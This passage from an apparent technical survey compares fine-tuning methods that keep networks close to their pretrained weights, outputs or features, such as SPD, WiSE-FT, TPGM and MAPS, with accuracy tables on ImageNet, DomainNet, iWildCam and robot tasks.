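Other ways of measuring distance relate more directly to a layer's output. *LARGO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MARS, which limits the sum of the absolute changes in each row of a layer's weight matrix. If this sum is at most γ, each of the layer's outputs differs from the pretrained layer's by at most γ times the largest absolute input. With γ = 0.1 and inputs between −3 and 3, the difference is at most 0.3. This bound follows from the same dual-norm argument as for linear scores, applied to the change in the weights.

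A single radius doesn't suit layers that need to change by different amounts, so TPGM, the trainable projected gradient method, learns a radius for each layer. It takes an ordinary training step, projects each layer's weights to within the current radius of their pretrained values, and measures the projected network's loss on validation data. It then adjusts the radii to reduce this loss and projects again. FTP, a faster successor, treats the radii as extra trainable parameters and updates them with a second optimiser. If the validation data come from the fine-tuning source, TPGM tunes the radii for in-distribution accuracy, so they may be wrong for other sources.

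WiSE-FT applies its limit after training. It fine-tunes the network freely, then averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones:

θ = (1 − a)·θ₀ + a·θ_fine-tuned

Setting a = 0.5 averages the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, which halves the distance fine-tuning moved them. This resembles uniform shrinkage in hospital risk models, but it shrinks the change in the weights instead of the weights themselves. It requires a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, as CLIP can.

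### Selective Projection Decay

Tian and colleagues argue that L2-SP fails because it pulls every layer toward its pretrained weights at every step. A strong penalty prevents the network from learning the task, and a weak one provides little protection. Their method, Selective Projection Decay (SPD), determines separately for each layer whether to pull it back and by how much.

At each step t, SPD calculates

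c = −g·(θₜ₋₁ − θ₀)

where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's weights. Moving the layer a small fraction s of the way back to its starting point would change the loss by about s·c. If c is negative, moving back would therefore reduce the loss on the current batch of training data, and SPD applies its penalty. If c is zero or positive, the layer moves freely.

A layer can drift outward even when moving back would reduce the loss, because the optimiser, Adam, follows an average of recent gradients instead of only the current one. SPD measures the drift with the deviation ratio

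r = max(0, new distance − old distance)/new distance

where the new distance is the one after the ordinary training step. The update is then

θₜ = θ̃ₜ − λr(θ̃ₜ − θ₀)

Suppose a layer has two weights whose displacement from their pretrained values is (2, 0), and its gradient is (0.1, −1). Then c = −0.2, so the penalty applies. If Adam's next step changes the displacement to (2, 1.5), the distance grows from 2.0 to 2.5, so r = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. With λ = 1, SPD removes 20 percent of the displacement, which leaves (1.6, 1.2) and a distance of exactly 2.0. The weights have still changed, but they are no further from their pretrained values than before the step. With λ = 0.5 the distance would be 2.25, and with λ = 2 it would be 1.5.

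This makes λ easier to interpret than in L2-SP, where the strength of the pull also depends on the learning rate. However, SPD has to keep a copy of the pretrained weights in memory. It doesn't need the copy with LoRA, a common method for large models that freezes the pretrained weights and trains corrections to them. Staying close to the pretrained model then means keeping the corrections small, so L2-SP becomes ordinary weight decay and SPD becomes a selective form of it.

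### Where both accuracies rise

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a collection of sketches. The table gives accuracy in percent. Shifted accuracy is the average over these four sets.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67.7 | 48.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.7 | 46.0 |
| L2-SP | 83.4 | 46.1 |
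| FTP | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| SPD | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| SPD, then weight averaging | 81.7 | 56.5 |

FTP and SPD improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, while L2-SP made almost no difference. WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, gained nearly ten points on the shifted sets but lost almost three on ImageNet. Applying the same averaging to the SPD network gave better results than WiSE-FT on both. SPD alone lost some of CLIP's robustness, since its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 49.1 percent, compared with 56.8 percent before fine-tuning.

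They also fine-tuned CLIP on each of the six styles in DomainNet and tested it on the other five. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then average accuracy on the other styles.

| Fine-tuned on | Plain fine-tuning | L2-SP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 84.8 / 39.3 | 82.3 / 37.3 | 87.1 / 45.9 |
| Clip art | 79.9 / 36.4 | 79.7 / 36.5 | 81.4 / 41.4 |
| Paintings | 74.9 / 35.5 | 73.5 / 33.6 | 77.8 / 39.6 |
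| Sketches | 72.3 / 34.3 | 71.1 / 35.8 | 74.0 / 39.4 |
| Quick drawings | 68.7 / 5.1 | 62.2 / 5.6 | 66.8 / 16.7 |
| Infographics | 52.7 / 34.5 | 53.3 / 34.9 | 56.4 / 40.8 |

SPD improved both accuracies in five of the six cases. For quick drawings it gave up two points in-distribution and gained almost twelve elsewhere.

A badly chosen λ does not fully explain L2-SP's poor results. On clip art, Tian and colleagues tried eleven penalty strengths, and none improved accuracy on shifted data by more than half a point over fine-tuning without a penalty. The strongest penalty reduced in-distribution accuracy to 27 percent, which is surprisingly low for a network so close to CLIP. One possible reason is that the penalty also held back a new last layer, which has no useful pretrained weights to stay close to. If so, exempting that layer would have made the test of L2-SP fairer.

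L2-SP did much better on a different network, fine-tuned to label every part of a photograph. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent, and the altered images had fog, blur, noise or changed brightness. L2-SP raised the score from 66.0 to 73.5 on clean images and from 44.0 to 56.7 on altered ones. TPGM reached 72.6 and 57.0, FTP 73.8 and 58.5, and SPD 74.3 and 60.1. L2-SP, the simplest penalty, therefore achieved most of SPD's gain. Since scores on clean images also rose by six to eight points, the limits probably reduced ordinary overfitting as well as protecting the pretrained features.

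### Where one accuracy is traded for the other

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison by some of the same researchers, was less favourable. They fine-tuned a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, with the same preprocessing and training schedule for every method. The table separates results on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and sketches from those on two sets of unusually difficult photographs, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-A-Plus.

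| Method | ImageNet | V2, R and sketches | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.4 | 55.6 | 35.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.0 | 25.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 56.1 | 36.2 |
| TPGM | 74.1 | 56.9 | 35.6 |
| SPD | 73.7 | 56.6 | 34.8 |

All three methods lost between 0.7 and 4.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet. They gained at most one point on the first group of shifted sets, but nine or ten on the difficult photographs. TPGM had the best trade-off and scored higher than SPD in every column. SPD's advantage over learned radii is therefore not well established, although SPD may still be preferable because it needs less computation.

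These methods can do worse than plain fine-tuning if the starting point is poor. Zhang and colleagues tested TPGM and FTP on a small vision transformer, ViT-S. Fine-tuned on DomainNet's photographs without a limit, it reached 73.7 percent accuracy on photographs and 33.4 percent on other styles. It reached 72.4 and 32.8 percent with TPGM, and 70.0 and 28.5 percent with FTP. On ImageNet, TPGM lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 71.0 percent, and from 33.7 to 30.5 percent on shifted data, while FTP slightly improved accuracy on shifted data. The pretrained features were apparently much weaker than CLIP's, since retraining only the last layer gave 23.6 percent on ImageNet, compared with 78.3 percent for the CLIP network of Tian and colleagues. Some of this difference may be due to tuning, but a network with weak features loses less by moving away from them.

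Weight averaging has the same problem. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, and tested it on nine shifted question sets. Average accuracy on these sets was 37.2 percent before fine-tuning and 62.6 percent after plain fine-tuning, but only 53.5 percent with WiSE-FT. In-distribution accuracy was also 15 points lower with WiSE-FT than with plain fine-tuning. SPD improved both accuracies by about one point. WiSE-FT's large gains on ImageNet's shifted sets came from a model that was more accurate on those sets before fine-tuning than after.

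### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

A serious objection to all these methods is that the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how differently the networks behave. The earlier ReLU networks 0.5·φ(8x) and 2·φ(2x) give the same output for every input, yet their weights, (8, 0.5) and (2, 2), are 6.2 apart. Changing the 0.5 in the first network to zero moves its weights by only 0.5 but makes its output zero for every input. Any distance limit between 0.5 and 6.2 would therefore allow this destructive change and rule out the harmless one.

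Two of the clip-art networks that Tian and colleagues trained, one with L2-SP and the other with SPD, ended up at the same distance of 0.34 from the pretrained weights. The L2-SP network had an accuracy of 78.9 percent in-distribution and 41.1 percent on shifted data, and the SPD network had 80.7 and 45.3 percent. Tian and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between distance and shifted accuracy among the SPD networks. But L2-SP reduced the distance just as much without improving shifted accuracy, so it evidently also matters which layers move and in which direction.

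Chopra and colleagues also report a strong correlation (−0.82) between how far networks' weights moved from CLIP's and how much accuracy the networks lost on eight other image collections. Two of their results are large exceptions. Plain fine-tuning changed the weights by 38 percent of their original norm but lost only 2 points of accuracy. PMG-AFT, a form of adversarial training designed to stay close to CLIP, changed them by 13 percent and lost 14 points. The networks that moved furthest had also gone through adversarial training, so the correlation may partly reflect that training instead of distance.

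The theory does not settle the matter. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, prove a bound for what they call gentle fine-tuning:

worst expected error on varied test data ≤ average training error + 2·(distance between the distributions over models before and after fine-tuning)

"Varied" means that the test inputs are spread widely enough over the possible inputs. The bound applies to random procedures that could produce many different models, and its distance compares the probabilities of those models. If the starting point and the result are single fixed networks, even a tiny difference between them gives the largest possible distance, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the starting distribution gives every answer with equal probability for every input, which is not true of CLIP without fine-tuning.

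Loukas and colleagues chose among trained networks by their distance from the starting weights instead of by validation accuracy. They tested this on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training but has the opposite relation in the hardest test group. Without other changes to the training, accuracy in the hardest group rose only from 10.2 to 11.0 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and average accuracy over the three groups fell from 51.4 to 49.8 percent. Accuracy in the hardest group reached 37 percent only when they also counted unusual training examples more heavily, and that result varied greatly between runs.

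### Limiting outputs and features instead

If behaviour is what matters, developers can penalise changes in behaviour directly. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, do this by comparing the outputs of the fine-tuned network f with those of the pretrained network f₀:

average of |f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|²

Here x̃ is a randomly altered copy of a training image, used as a substitute for data from the new source. Another term favors matching predictions for an image and its altered copy.

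Yuan and colleagues compared their method with L2-SP and with LDIFS, which penalises changes in the network's internal features on the training images. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, followed by average accuracy on shifted versions of it.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.3 / 49.8 | 68.3 / 59.4 | 59.8 / 43.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.2 / 45.4 | 81.3 / 54.1 | 76.2 / 41.6 |
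| L2-SP (weights) | 77.6 / 47.5 | 75.5 / 62.4 | 64.4 / 42.4 |
| LDIFS (features) | 77.3 / 50.1 | 81.4 / 60.5 | 76.4 / 41.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues (outputs) | 79.0 / 52.2 | 83.3 / 63.0 | 76.9 / 46.3 |

L2-SP improved accuracy on both ImageNet and shifted data for ViT-B/32. For ViT-B/16, it lost six points on ImageNet and gained eight on shifted data. For ResNet-50, it lost twelve points on ImageNet and gained less than one on shifted data. These large losses suggest that the penalty was too strong for the latter two networks, so a weaker one might have compared better. LDIFS lost no accuracy on ImageNet, but its gains for ResNet-50 were negligible.

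The output-based method did best in every column, but part of its advantage comes from the altered images. For ViT-B/32, rewarding consistent answers without any limit on outputs raised accuracy on the shifted sets from 45.4 to 48.5 percent, and adding the output limit raised it further to 52.2 percent. A fairer test of the objection to weight distance would add the same consistency term to L2-SP. Limiting outputs isn't enough by itself. Lipsum-FT, which preserves how well images match random pieces of text, did no better than plain fine-tuning on ViT-B/32's shifted sets.

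Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned the three networks on iWildCam, the camera-trap collection on which weight decay towards zero had not produced the best network. L2-SP improved macro F1 on both old and new cameras for every network, but the baseline was probably poorly tuned. Plain fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 scored 32.8 on old cameras and 22.3 on new ones, whereas Morelli and colleagues report 47.2 and 35.6 for the same network. L2-SP scored 38.5 and 26.1, which is also below Morelli and colleagues' results.

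Morelli and colleagues tested two limits on how features change. One is a plain L2 penalty on changes in the final image representation. The other, SAE-FT, uses the dictionary from their sparse autoencoder. It penalises the network for using entries that CLIP did not use for the same image, but lets it change the strength of entries that CLIP did use. For example, CLIP had misclassified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "schooner" entry was weaker but still present, and the "pirate ship" entry was stronger than it.

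The plain feature penalty reached 82.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 64.5 percent on the shifted sets. SAE-FT reached 82.9 and 64.6 percent, so the dictionary added almost nothing to accuracy. WiSE-FT's figures, which Morelli and colleagues took from the original WiSE-FT study, are 81.7 and 64.4 percent. Limiting features seems to give about the same robustness as averaging weights, with about one point more accuracy on ImageNet. WiSE-FT preserved 43 percent of CLIP's dictionary entries, compared with 67 percent for the plain feature penalty and 78 percent for SAE-FT. Accuracy on these shifted sets apparently does not depend closely on how many of the original features are preserved.

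The differences were larger on iWildCam, where CLIP does badly without fine-tuning.

| Method | Macro F1, old cameras | Macro F1, new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| WiSE-FT, best average | 44.8 | 33.1 |
| L2 penalty on features | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 |

WiSE-FT did worse than plain fine-tuning on both, even with the best choice of a. The plain feature penalty also did slightly worse on new cameras. SAE-FT did better, perhaps because it lets the network change the strength of existing features, but its score on new cameras had a standard deviation of 1.6 across three runs.

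### Robot control

Models that control robots often start from a pretrained model of images and text, because recordings of robots performing tasks are scarce. Fine-tuning teaches the model to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, extend SPD to such models by giving each part its own strength. For part k of n, counted from the image encoders to the language layers,

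λₖ = λ_max·(1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

With four parts and λ_max = 3, the penalty strengths are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first image encoder, DINOv2, stays closest to its pretrained weights, while the last language layers can change freely. New parts, such as the one that produces the movements, also have no penalty.

Huang and colleagues chose this order after experimenting with freezing different parts of the model. Freezing the language layers left a simulated robot almost unable to perform any task, whereas freezing an image encoder helped. The table gives success rates in percent for MiniVLA-OFT, a small control model, on familiar tasks and on tasks with new surroundings or objects.

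| Method | Familiar tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| SPD with one strength | 26.5 | 13.6 |
| DINOv2 frozen | 30.5 | 31.8 |
| MAPS | 30.0 | 35.8 |

MAPS did much better than SPD with a single strength, but freezing DINOv2 achieved most of that gain. The benefit varied between models. For the larger OpenVLA-OFT, MAPS raised success on shifted tasks from 8.7 to 17.1 percent with no change on familiar ones. For MiniVLA-VQ, it raised success on shifted tasks by only 1.5 points and lowered success on familiar tasks by the same amount. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, MAPS improved average success on shifted tasks for all four models tested, but never to more than 7 percent.

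Huang and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on 600 demonstrations of lifting a can, stacking blocks, stacking cups and closing a laptop. The shifted versions of these tasks used a different can, a raised block, cups of other colours and another laptop. With ten attempts per task, MAPS raised success over plain fine-tuning from 40.0 to 72.5 percent on the familiar tasks and from 25.0 to 52.5 percent on the shifted ones. They attribute the large gain on familiar tasks to the plain model overfitting the few demonstrations. Chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain differences this large by itself. But they compared MAPS only with plain fine-tuning on the real arm, so freezing DINOv2 might have worked just as well.
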